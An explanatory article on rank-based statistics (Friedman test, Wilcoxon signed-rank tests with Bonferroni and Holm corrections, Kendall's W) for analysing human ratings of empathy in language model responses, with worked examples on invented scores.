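# Friedman, Wilcoxon and Kendall's W tests for human ratings of empathy in language model responses

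## How people rate the empathy of model responses, and what the data look like

The Friedman test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and Kendall's W are statistical methods that use ranks instead of raw scores to compare several things assessed by the same judges or on the same tasks. Researchers in artificial intelligence use them to compare large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on qualities that human readers usually judge, including empathy. Empathy matters because many people now bring personal troubles to chatbots. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) cites a survey in which a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support.

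People can score the empathy of each model's replies from 1 to 5, but using the average scores to find the most empathetic model has two problems. The step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, and scores from the same person, or for replies to the same message, tend to rise and fall together.

### A typical study

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, asked five chatbots 44 questions that parents might have about vitamin D deficiency. They put each question to each chatbot once, in a new chat each time, which produced 220 replies. They then removed the chatbots' names and shuffled the replies, and five health professionals scored the replies for empathy on a single item from 1 to 5.

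In such a study, a *prompt* is the user message that every compared model answers, and a *rater* (called an "annotator" in some papers) is a person who scores the replies. A *Likert-type item* is a question with a few ordered answers, such as 1 for no empathy up to 5 for very high empathy. It is named after Rensis Likert, who developed the format in 1932, according to *Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable*.

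The design is common. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots with clinicians. In all but one, the raters did not know who or what had written each reply. Eight studies used a single item scored from 1 to 5, and 14 of the 15 measured empathy with an unvalidated tool.

Researchers hide the source of a response because knowing it may change how people rate the response, though the evidence on this is mixed. Festor and colleagues showed people relationship advice written by humans or by OpenAI's GPT-4, under labels that did not always match the true author. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, the labels had no significant effect on any rating. In the second, with 500 participants and more prominent labels, advice labelled as AI-written scored 3.08 for emotional empathy, against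 3.41 for advice labelled as human. They did not test whether naming one AI company rather than another would shift scores in the same way, but hiding names takes little effort.

Hiding the source of a reply completely is harder. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LLM replies can have telltale habits of phrasing, punctuation and emoji use. Shi and colleagues kept the replies' original length and formatting because parents would see these too, so they called their evaluation "de-identified and randomized rather than fully blinded".

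### What raters judge

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into *cognitive empathy*, which is understanding what another person feels, and *affective empathy*, which is responding emotionally to what they feel. If a user writes that her dog has died, a reply that remarks how quiet the house must be in the mornings shows understanding, while "I'm so sorry, sending you a hug" offers warmth and little else. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) points out that people can show one kind without the other. Someone may recognise distress and offer no support, or respond emotionally without grasping the situation.

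The two can also receive different ratings. Festor and colleagues used separate items, asking whether the writer of a text seemed to detect the other person's emotional state and whether the writer seemed to experience similar emotions or situations. GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice on the first (4.08 against 3.56 in the first experiment) and showed no reliable difference on the second. A single "empathy" item would have combined these results, and nobody could have told which of the two the raters had in mind.

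Differences in wording also make it less clear what the ratings measure. Howcroft and colleagues list items about how "empathetic or friendly" a reply is, about "bedside manner" and about compassion. Some researchers therefore give raters instructions. Uzun (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Explicitness on Cognitive and Affective Empathy*, a bachelor's thesis that used a 0–10 scale, told raters that advice or factual information alone does not count as empathy. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, labelled every point of their scale: "not empathetic", "slightly empathetic", "moderately empathetic", "empathetic" and "very empathetic". They asked raters whether a reply would make a potential user feel understood, respected, supported and not judged.

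However the question is worded, the score measures *perceived empathy*, the impression a text makes on a reader, and is not evidence that the model feels anything. For this reason, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) studied how words may make someone feel empathised with, rather than empathy as a trait of the model. The reader is also seldom the person who needed the support, and different readers can give different answers. In the study by Wang and colleagues, psychiatrists gave a score of 4 or 5 to 54.2% of the replies from Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and 43.8% of those from DeepSeek-V3. Volunteers without medical training, judging as potential users, gave those scores to 27.1% of Gemini's replies and 31.2% of DeepSeek's. A finding that one model is "more empathetic" therefore needs to specify who the raters were.

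### Why the scores are related

Al Kafi, Moni and Banshal (2026), in *Reasoning Over Recall*, asked three students to rate the replies of four models to 50 mental-health prompts, and analysed the ratings with the Friedman test, the Wilcoxon test and Kendall's W. They said they chose tests of this kind because the same people had rated all four models and the ratings were ordinal. A test can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

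Some people readily give a 5 and others hardly ever do. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, differences between raters accounted for 27 to 32% of the variation in empathy scores, depending on the item. Differences between the texts accounted for another 19 to 22%, so two people who read the same text also tended to give related scores. Prompts have a similar effect, because a message about a bereavement gives every model more opportunity to express sympathy than a question about dosage does. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024) compares GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral and human writers, and its statistical model therefore has separate terms for the rater and for the post that the replies answer.

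Rank tests deal with the problem by comparing models only within a *block*. A block is one row of the data table, and the analyst ranks all the models within it. It can be a prompt, a rater, or one rater's scores on one prompt, and the choice can change the result substantially. A harsh rater or an unpromising prompt lowers every score in its row but leaves their order largely unchanged. The number of blocks is *N* and the number of models is *k*. Shi and colleagues used each question as a block, giving *N* = 44 and *k* = 5, and stated that their comparisons rested on 44 blocks, not 220 independent observations.

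Independence matters because of how a statistical test works. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), three models answered the same 101 Reddit posts and received mean empathy scores of 4.18 (GPT-4 Turbo), 4.14 (Llama 3.1) and 4.20 (Qwen 2.5). Qwen scored highest, but with another 101 posts it might well have scored lowest. A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that there is no real difference. Here, it is that the models are equally good and only chance put one above another. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, most researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 means that equally good models would produce differences at least this large in about 3 studies out of 100, not that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being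 true.

Calculating that probability requires an assumption about how the scores could have fallen by chance, and tests for independent groups assume that each score could have fallen independently of all the others. The Kruskal–Wallis test, which is one of these, ranks all the scores from all the models together, ignoring which prompt each belongs to. Wang and colleagues used it to compare eight models that had answered the same 48 questions. They justified it on the grounds that their data were ordinal and non-normal, which meets the second of Al Kafi's reasons but does not address the first. Ignoring the prompts usually makes real differences between models harder to detect, because variation between easy and hard prompts stays in the comparison as noise. This does not cast doubt on the significant differences they found, but they may have missed others.

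### May one average the scores?

*Ordinal data* have categories with an order but no known distances between them. A 4 is better than a 3, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes in a discussion of model evaluation, but the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. On Wang and colleagues' scale, nobody has established that the change from "slightly" to "moderately" empathetic is as big as the change from "empathetic" to "very empathetic".

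The classic objection to averaging such scores comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. He argued that if only the order of the scores carries information, any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original, and a statistic is legitimate only if it survives the relabelling. The median, or middle score, survives because the same case stays in the middle, but the mean does not. Syiem and Velloso (2026) remark in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would serve as well as 1 to 5. If one model scores 4 on each of two prompts and another scores 5 and 2, the first has the higher mean with the usual labels, by 4 to 3.5. With the other labels the second has the higher mean, by 21.5 to 16, even though the raters' judgements are the same.

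Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that treating ordinal scores as if they were equally spaced can produce differences where none exist, hide real ones, and even reverse the order of two groups. Averaging over several items did not solve the problem.

Defenders of the mean argue that it often works in practice, and Stevens himself made an early version of this argument. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he wrote that strictly speaking means "ought not to be used" with ordinal scales, but granted that "in numerous instances it leads to fruitful results". He added that the error is only as large as the inequality of the intervals. Recent comparisons often support him. *RbtAct* (2026) evaluates a system that writes feedback on research papers, using both mean scores and ordinal tests on the same 1–5 ratings, and the main conclusions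 agree. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) fits both linear and ordinal regressions to viewers' ratings of video captions, and explains that similar results should be expected because the ratings had little skew and did not pile up at either end of the scale.

Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, takes a middle position. Stevens's rules concern what numbers mean, but a test's validity depends on its statistical assumptions, which rarely include the level of measurement. On this view, researchers would do better to check whether those assumptions are plausible for their data than to look up which statistics Stevens allowed.

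Following that advice means being cautious with empathy ratings, because the reassuring results hold for scores well spread over the scale, and current chatbots often score near the top. In the study by Shi and colleagues, two of the five chatbots had a median empathy score of 5.00, with the middle half of their scores between 4.80 and 5.00. When most replies get the highest mark, the mean depends heavily on the distance assumed between a 4 and a 5. Most empathy studies also use a single item. Syiem and Velloso report that researchers still disagree about whether methods that assume equal distances between scores suit scales combining several items, but largely agree in rejecting them for a single item.

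Ranks avoid the assumption, but they make real effects harder to detect because a large lead counts no more than a small one. Syiem and Velloso point out, for example, that scores of 7, 1 and 2 give the same ranks as scores of 5, 1 and 2. Some rank methods also still partly depend on the assumption. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test starts by subtracting one score from another, and the size of that difference is clear only if the distances between points on the scale are known.

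### An example

The following scores are invented. One rater has scored four models, A to D, on their replies to eight prompts. Each prompt is a block, so there are N = 8 blocks and k = 4 models.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
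| 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Counted by model, the 32 scores spread as follows.

| Model | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.88 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3.13 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.88 |

The rater never used the lowest category, and three quarters of the scores are 3s and 4s. With so few categories in use, equal scores are likely. Two or more equal scores within a block are a *tie*, and each tied model gets the average of the ranks that the tied models occupy. On prompt 1, counting from the lowest score, C and D occupy ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5, while B gets 3 and A gets 4. All eight rows contain a tie, and on prompt 4 three models have the same score.

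The rows also show why a score has to be compared with the others in its block. Model D's 3 on prompt 5 is the lowest score in its row, but on prompt 7, where every model did worse, B and C tie for second place with 3s.

In these data, the means fall in the order A, B, C, D under any labels that keep the categories in order, but the sizes of the gaps between them depend on the labels. With labels 1 to 5, the widest gap between neighbours is between B and C, at 0.75 points. With labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, it is between A and B.

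Model A has the highest score, alone or shared, on all eight prompts, while C beats D on four prompts, loses on two and ties on two. Three questions follow, and each of the three methods answers one of them:

- **Friedman test:** do any of the four models differ, or could chance alone have produced rankings this uneven?
- **Wilcoxon signed-rank tests with a Bonferroni correction:** which models differ from which? Four models make six pairs, and the correction allows for the extra chances of a false positive that come with six tests.
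- **Kendall's W:** how similar are the rankings from one block to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1? Since the blocks here are prompts and there is only one rater, a high W would mean that this person ranked the models in much the same way on every prompt. Whether other people would agree is something these data cannot show.

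## The Friedman test: do any of the models differ?

The standard method for comparing several averages, the *analysis of variance* (ANOVA), measures the variation between the averages against the variation left over. Its p-values assume that the leftover variation follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Empathy scores with only five possible values, many of them near the top, do not follow one. In *The use of ranks to avoid the assumption of normality* (1937), the economist Milton Friedman replaced scores with ranks, because one can work out how ranks fall by chance without knowing how the scores are distributed. He published a short correction in 1939. That year Kendall and Babington Smith reached much the same calculation while studying how far several judges agree, and in 1940 Friedman compared their way of judging significance with his own.

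The Friedman test is an *omnibus test*, meaning a single test of whether any of the models differ, which does not identify the ones that do. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses to Dental Patient Questions* (Ispir, Aslan and Akay, 2026) used it to compare four chatbots' answers, with 33 dental questions as the blocks.

### From scores to a p-value

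The first step is to rank the models within each block, from the lowest score to the highest, with tied models sharing the average of their ranks. The invented scores for models A to D then become:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 2 |
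| 7 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Rank sum** | **30.5** | **23** | **14.5** | **12** |

Each row's ranks add up to 10, so the four rank sums total 80. If the models were equally good, each would have an expected rank sum of 20, or N(k + 1)/2 in general. The actual sums differ from 20 by +10.5, +3, −5.5 and −8. Squaring these differences and adding them gives S = 213.5, which measures how far apart the rank sums are.

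S grows with the number of prompts and models, so Friedman rescaled it. Without ties, his statistic is

Q = 12S / (Nk(k + 1))

which here is 12 × 213.5 / 160 = 16.01. Textbooks often print an equivalent formula that uses the squared rank sums themselves and subtracts 3N(k + 1) at the end.

Jan and Shieh (2025) show in *An improved nonparametric test and sample size procedures for the randomized complete block designs* that the rescaled Q averages k − 1 when the models are equally good, however many blocks there are. With four models that average is 3, so 16.01 is large. To find out how unusual it is, the analyst compares it with the *chi-squared distribution*, which describes sums of squared, independent, normally distributed quantities. The number of independent quantities is the *degrees of freedom*. For the Friedman test it is k − 1, because the four rank sums must total 80, so any three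 of them determine the fourth. Chance alone would produce a value of 16.01 or more in about one in 900 studies (p = 0.0011).

### The correction for ties

That p-value is too large because the formula assumes that every row contains the ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ties reduce the spread of the ranks. The squared distances from the average rank of 2.5 add up to 5 in a row without ties, 4.5 in a row with one tied pair, and 3 in prompt 4, where three models tie. With less spread within the rows, the rank sums tend to differ less by chance, so a given S is stronger evidence that the models differ.

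The correction divides Q by the fraction of the spread that remains. Seven rows with 4.5 and one with 3 make 34.5, out of the 40 that eight rows without ties would have, so the divisor is 34.5 / 40 = 0.8625. Most software manuals write it as

1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (Nk(k² − 1))

where t is the number of models in each group of ties. Each tied pair adds 6 to the sum and the triple adds 24, which gives 1 − 66/480, again 0.8625. The corrected statistic is 16.01 / 0.8625 = 18.57, with a p-value of about 0.0003.

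StatsDirect's *Friedman and Cochran Q Tests* builds the correction into a single formula, which amounts to

Q = (k − 1)S / V

where V is the total spread within the rows, here 34.5. This version works with or without ties. It also shows that a prompt on which every model gets the same score has no effect on the corrected Q, since it adds nothing to S or to V.

How much the correction matters depends on the data. Unistat's *Friedman Two-Way ANOVA* has a worked example with the same dimensions, eight rows and four columns, but only one tied pair, and there the correction raises the statistic from 14.96 to 15.15. The effect can be much larger when scores pile up at one end of the scale. Suppose models X and Y score 4 on all of 20 prompts, while Z scores 4 on twelve of them and 5 on the other eight. Without the correction, Q is 4.8, which is not significant (p = 0.09). With it, Q is 16 (p = 0.0003).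 Minitab corrects for ties whenever a block contains them, according to its *Methods and formulas for Friedman Test*, but anyone computing Q from the simple formula has to make the correction separately.

### Relabelling the scale

The test uses only the order of the scores within a row, so it meets Stevens's requirement that a statistic for ordinal data should not change under any relabelling that keeps the order. Replacing the labels 1 to 5 with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 changes the scores on prompt 8 from 5, 4, 3 and 4 to 41, 16, 7 and 16, but their ranks are still 4, 2.5, 1 and 2.5. The ranks in every other row also stay the same, so Q is still 18.57.

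The labels could even differ from row to row. If each block is a different person, one rater's 4 may stand for as much empathy as another's 5, and the test needs no correction for this. This is an advantage for empathy ratings because people use the scale so differently.

Merging categories can change the test statistic because it creates ties. If an analyst combined scores of 4 and 5 into a single "empathetic" category, Q in the example would fall from 18.57 to 14.69.

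Averaging several raters' scores before ranking also loses the protection. It assumes equal distances between scores, which ranking was meant to avoid, so relabelling the scores can change which of two averages is higher. Ispir and colleagues averaged three dentists' scores for each answer before ranking the chatbots. They wanted to compare the chatbots on the panel's joint judgement, and averaging also reduces the number of ties.

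### What the null hypothesis says

The null hypothesis of the Friedman test is that within each block, every assignment of the observed scores to the models is equally likely. On prompt 2 the rater gave the scores 4, 4, 3 and 2. If the hypothesis is true, model D got the 2 by chance, and all 24 ways of assigning those scores to the four models were equally likely. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*, and Agresti and Pendergast (1986) state the hypothesis of no effect in these terms. The hypothesis does not restrict which scores appear in a block, so the rater may be harsh on one prompt and generous on the next. The test also assumes that the blocks are independent, and whether they are depends on what counts as a block.

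Rayner and Livingston (2023), in *Relating the Friedman test adjusted for ties, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel mean score test*, describe the null hypothesis slightly differently, as equality of the models' score distributions. The two descriptions agree if the scores within a block vary independently after accounting for the block's general level. They can differ when some of the models are closely related. For example, two of three models might be near-identical versions of one system that always get the same score, while the third is equally likely to score above or below them. All three can have the same distribution of scores, but the scores are not exchangeable because only the two related models always match. With many prompts, the test would then give a significant result at the 5% level in about 8% of studies.

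A more common mistake is to say that the test compares medians. Models X, Y and Z above all have a median of 4, but the corrected test still finds a clear difference because Z is more likely to get a 5. An exact calculation confirms this. On each of eight prompts, one reply got a 5. If the models were equally good, each would have the same chance of getting that 5, and the probability of the same model getting all eight would be 3 × (1/3)⁸, or about 0.0005.

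Software manuals encourage the mistake. R Documentation's *friedman.test* gives the null hypothesis as equal "location parameters" (typical values, such as means or medians) apart from the effect of blocks. That is correct if the models' score distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift up or down, which Jan and Shieh also assume. But on a scale that stops at 5, the scores of a model that gets mostly 5s cannot shift upwards without their distribution changing shape. In *The effects of misconceptions on the properties of friedman's test*, St Laurent and Turk used simulations to show that when the distributions differ in variance or skew, using the test to look for differences in location can produce more false positives than the significance level allows.

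It is safer to conclude from a significant result, as StatsDirect does, that at least one model tends to get higher scores than at least one other. The test can also miss differences in how much models' scores vary. If one model always scores 3 and another alternates between 1 and 5, each ranks higher equally often, so their rank sums are equal and Q is 0, even though a user in distress would have good reason to care which one replied.

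### What ranking leaves out

Ranks show which model scored higher, but not by how much. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, call this "magnitude-blindness" and illustrate it with invented accuracy figures for three machine learning methods on 40 datasets. Method A scores 0.81 and method B scores 0.80 on 30 of the datasets, while on the other ten A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.95. A has the better average rank (1.25 against 1.75, where 1 is best), even though its average accuracy is 0.63 and B's is 0.84.

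As a remedy, Rajabinasab and colleagues propose weighting the ranks by the size of the gaps. This makes sense for accuracy, which has a natural unit, but for a single empathy item it would require knowing how far apart the scores are, which ordinal data don't show. They acknowledge that gaps may not be comparable from one dataset to another, and that this is the main reason for using ranks. Still, the example is a good reason to look at the scores as well as the test, because a model that is slightly warmer on most prompts and cold on a few would do well in a Friedman test.

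Ranking within blocks also discards comparisons between blocks. If the four models score 5, 4, 3 and 2 on a prompt, their ranks are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Scores in the same order that differed only slightly on a finer scale would give the same ranks, though the larger differences seem to be stronger evidence of which model is better. Quade (1979) proposed giving more weight to the more credible rankings, which in the usual version of his test are those from blocks with a wider range of scores. His method assumes that block effects are additive, meaning that an easy prompt raises every model's score by the same amount. That is doubtful with ratings from 1 to 5, because the distances between scores are unknown and a model that already has a 5 cannot go higher. Simulation studies can estimate how much the Friedman test loses by ignoring the differences between blocks.

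### With two models it becomes the sign test

The amount that the Friedman test ignores is easiest to see with two models. Each row can then have only three outcomes: the first model wins, the second wins, or they tie. If the first wins a times and the second b times, the corrected statistic simplifies to

Q = (a − b)² / (a + b)

With two models, the Friedman test is the large-sample version of the *sign test*, which counts wins and losses, ignores ties and checks whether the split is consistent with tossing a fair coin. The Friedman test extends this to three or more models. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also compares two models, but it partly accounts for the size of the differences, so it is not the two-model version of the Friedman test.

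In the example, A beats B on five prompts and ties on three, so Q is 5²/5 = 5, and the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives p = 0.025. The coin-tossing calculation gives the exact p-value, which is the probability of five heads or five tails in five tosses, 2/32 or 0.0625. The difference is therefore significant at the 0.05 level under the chi-squared approximation but not under the exact calculation, which is correct. The chi-squared distribution only approximates the distribution of Q, and the approximation can be poor when there are few blocks.

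### The largest possible value

Q has an upper limit, which matters for small samples because chi-squared has none. Suppose there are no ties and every block ranks the models in the same order. The lowest model has a rank sum of N, the next 2N, and so on up to kN. These sums differ from their average by N times the amounts by which the numbers 1 to k differ from (k + 1)/2. The squares of those amounts add up to k(k² − 1)/12, so S = N²k(k² − 1)/12. Putting this into the formula for Q gives

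Q = 12/(Nk(k + 1)) × N²k(k² − 1)/12 = N(k − 1)

Q is largest when the models have the same ranking in every block, because differences between blocks partly cancel out in the rank sums. For eight prompts and four models, the maximum is 24. Dividing Q by this maximum gives Kendall's W.

With ties, Q still cannot exceed the limit, but it reaches the limit only if every row has the same pattern of ties. The patterns differ in the example, so Q would be only 20.7 even if the scores in each row were rearranged to put A first, B second, C third and D last or tied.

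### Small samples

If the models are equally good and there are no ties, Q has a variance of 2(k − 1)(N − 1)/N, according to Jan and Shieh. The chi-squared distribution has a variance of 2(k − 1). Q therefore varies slightly less than the approximation assumes and has a shorter upper tail, so the chi-squared p-values tend to be too large when there are more than three models and few blocks. Q's variance is an eighth smaller than the chi-squared variance with eight blocks, and the difference is negligible with 44, as in the study by Shi and colleagues.

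Iman and Davenport (1980), in *Approximations of the critical region of the Friedman statistic*, called the chi-squared approximation "grossly inaccurate" for most common combinations of blocks and treatments. They studied an alternative that converts Q into another statistic:

F = (N − 1)Q / (N(k − 1) − Q)

The denominator is the distance between Q and its maximum, so F grows very quickly as the blocks approach complete agreement. An ordinary analysis of variance on the ranks gives the same F. The F distribution has k − 1 and (N − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom. In the example, F is 7 × 18.57 / (24 − 18.57), or about 23.9, on 3 and 21 degrees of freedom.

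The documentation of the IMSL software library says that in general "the F approximation is considered best". Jan and Shieh's results are less one-sided. They compared the approximations with exact probabilities for samples without ties, including four treatments in eight blocks. Where the exact probability was 0.051, chi-squared gave 0.058 and F gave 0.045. Where it was 0.011, they gave 0.016 and 0.007. At this sample size, then, the two were wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions: chi-squared was too cautious and F too ready to find a difference. Simulations with four treatments showed the same pattern and how it fades. At the 5% level, the false-positive rates were:

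| Blocks | Chi-squared | Iman–Davenport F |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| 15 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 4.6% | 4.9% |

Jan and Shieh recommend their own modified F, which was usually closer to the exact values. The choice of approximation matters most with very few blocks. In an old agricultural experiment that they reanalyse, with five levels of potash fertiliser and three blocks, chi-squared gives p = 0.066, the Iman–Davenport version gives 0.020 and their own gives 0.036. The result is significant at the 5% level according to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for the Friedman Test*, because Q was 8.8 and the critical value for five treatments and three blocks is 8.533.

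For four models and eight blocks, the York table gives critical values of 7.650 at the 5% level and 10.50 at the 1% level. The example's 18.57 and the uncorrected 16.01 are both far above these. The p-value is much less certain. Chi-squared gives 0.0003, Jan and Shieh's version about 0.00003, and the Iman–Davenport version about 0.0000006. All three lead to the same decision, but p-values this small are only rough, and the data support no more precision than "p < 0.001".

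Tables of exact critical values assume that there are no ties, but five-point ratings usually contain some. A *permutation test* allows for ties because it calculates the distribution of Q under the null hypothesis from the observed scores. A computer shuffles the scores within each row, which preserves the row's ties, and recalculates Q. It repeats this many times, often 10,000, and the p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which Q is at least as large as the observed value. For small sets of ratings, the computer can instead try every possible arrangement, which gives an exact p-value.

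The chi-squared and exact p-values can differ greatly when the blocks are raters and there are only a few of them. If three raters put four models in the same order without ties, Q is at its maximum of 9, and chi-squared gives p = 0.029. The exact p-value is 1/24², or 0.0017, because each of the other two raters has one chance in 24 of matching the first rater's order by chance. With two raters and four models, complete agreement has an exact p-value of 1/24, or 0.042, but chi-squared gives 0.11, so its result could never be significant at the 0.05 level. Two raters and three models are too few for any method, because even complete agreement would happen by chance one time in six.

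## Wilcoxon comparisons with Bonferroni correction: which models differ?

To find out which of the four models in the example differ, researchers compare them two at a time. These are called *post hoc comparisons* because they follow the omnibus test. A common choice is the signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945. It was the most frequent pairwise test in Syiem and Velloso's review of how human–computer interaction researchers analyse ordinal data.

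### From differences to a p-value

The test starts from the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt. The analyst sets aside the prompts with no difference and ranks the other differences by size, ignoring their signs and averaging tied ranks as before. In the Friedman test the ranks compare models within a prompt, but here they compare prompts with each other, so a prompt gets a high rank if one model won it by a lot. Two of the six pairs look like this:

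| Prompt | B − D | Rank of size | C − D | Rank of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 2.5 | 0 | – |
| 2 | +2 | 5.5 | +1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | +1 | 2.5 | +1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 5 | +2 | 5.5 | +1 | 3.5 |
| 6 | +1 | 2.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| 7 | +1 | 2.5 | +1 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 0 | – | −1 | 3.5 |

W+ is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences, and W− is the sum of the ranks of the negative ones. B never scored below D, so W+ is 21 and W− is 0. For C and D, W+ is 14 and W− is 7. With n non-zero differences, the two sums total n(n + 1)/2, which is 21 for both pairs.

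If two models are equally good, each non-zero difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs for six differences are equally likely. Only two patterns, all plus and all minus, are as one-sided as the differences between B and D, so the exact p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. For C and D, all the ranks are the same, so only the number of minus signs matters. There are 22 patterns with two or fewer minus signs and 22 with two or fewer plus signs, which gives p = 44/64, or 0.69.

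With many prompts, software often replaces this count with a normal approximation. If the models are equally good, W+ has a mean of half the sum of the ranks and a variance of a quarter of the sum of the squared ranks. These formulas, which Klamer (2025) derives in *Kornbrot's Rank Difference Test*, also hold when there are ties.

Because large differences get high ranks, the Wilcoxon test can favour the model that wins less often. If one model wins twelve prompts by one point and loses eight by three points, W+ is 78 and W− is 132. The Friedman test and the sign test would favour the model with twelve wins. The Wilcoxon null hypothesis is that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, which is always true if the two models' scores are exchangeable. But a significant result does not show that the median difference is nonzero.

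### Prompts on which two models tie

Zero differences are common on a five-point scale and make up 10 of the 48 differences in the example. Wilcoxon recommended dropping them before ranking, but John Pratt showed in 1959 that this can have perverse results. Suppose that, on a finer scale, one model beats another on eleven prompts by between 2 and 17 points, loses on one by 18 and ties on another. With the tie dropped, p is 0.034. If the tie were a one-point loss instead, p would fall to 0.027, so a worse record would count as stronger evidence in the model's favour.

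Pratt's method includes the zeros when ranking, then leaves them out of the sums. In this example it gives p = 0.024 with the tie and 0.027 with the loss, so the p-value is correctly lower with the tie. The method raises every other rank by the number of zeros, so small differences count for more relative to large ones. This can raise or lower the p-value compared with dropping the zeros. In another of Pratt's datasets, which a user posted to an R mailing list under the title *The three routines in R that calculate the wilcoxon signed-rank test give different p-values*, the model with more wins lost only by small amounts. Dropping the two zeros gives p = 0.055, and Pratt's method gives 0.090.

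Neither method is better for all data, according to a 1973 comparison by W. J. Conover that Klamer summarises. For single five-point items, simulations by Derrick and White (2017) in *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question* provide some evidence in favour of Pratt's version, which kept the false-positive rate closer to its intended level. The choice does not affect the example, because in every pair the non-zero differences either all have the same sign or are all the same size.

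The default treatment of zeros differs between programs. The Python library SciPy drops them, and so does SAS, according to *R vs SAS vs StatXact*. The statistics program JMP uses Pratt's method, which is also the default in the R add-on package coin (*Symmetry Tests*). R's own function used to drop zeros, but according to the R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, it keeps them for exact p-values from version 4.6.0 and for approximate p-values from version 4.7.0. Hyde (2026), in *What's New in R 4.6.0?*, announced version 4.6.0 for April 2026. If a paper reports a signed-rank test without naming the software and version, readers therefore can't be sure how the test handled zeros.

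Averaging scores over several raters can also lead to ranking errors, because computers store most fractions inexactly. Two differences that should be equal may come out slightly unequal and get different ranks. In a SciPy example with four pairs, rounding the differences before the test changes p from 0.56 to 0.50.

### Correcting for six comparisons

Each test at the 0.05 level has up to a 5% chance of a false positive. Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests. If no models differ and the tests are independent, each with exactly a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests is called the *family-wise error rate*. The 26% is only a guide here, because each model takes part in three of the comparisons, so the tests are not independent.

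The *Bonferroni correction* works whether or not the tests are independent. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so with six tests at a level of 0.05/6 = 0.0083, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 5%. An equivalent method is to multiply each p-value by six, cap the result at 1, and compare it with 0.05.

*Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and finds at least as many differences. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5, the third with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The guarantee holds because the limit rises only as pairs are found to differ. If three of the six pairs are really equal, for example, the procedure can find at most the other three to differ before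 it tests one of the equal pairs. The limit at that point is at most 0.05/3, and the chance that any of the three equal pairs has a p-value that small is at most 5%.

The results for the example are as follows, with wins, losses and ties counted for the first model in each pair.

| Pair | Wins–losses–ties | p | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | 8–0–0 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| A–D | 8–0–0 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
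| B–D | 6–0–2 | 0.031 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| A–B | 5–0–3 | 0.0625 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| B–C | 5–0–3 | 0.0625 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| C–D | 4–2–2 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |

Only A–C and A–D remain significant after correction. This rater scored A's replies as more empathetic than those of C and D. A and B may still differ, since A never scored below B. Holm's procedure leads to the same decisions here, but it would have counted a third-smallest p-value of 0.012 as significant, which Bonferroni would not.

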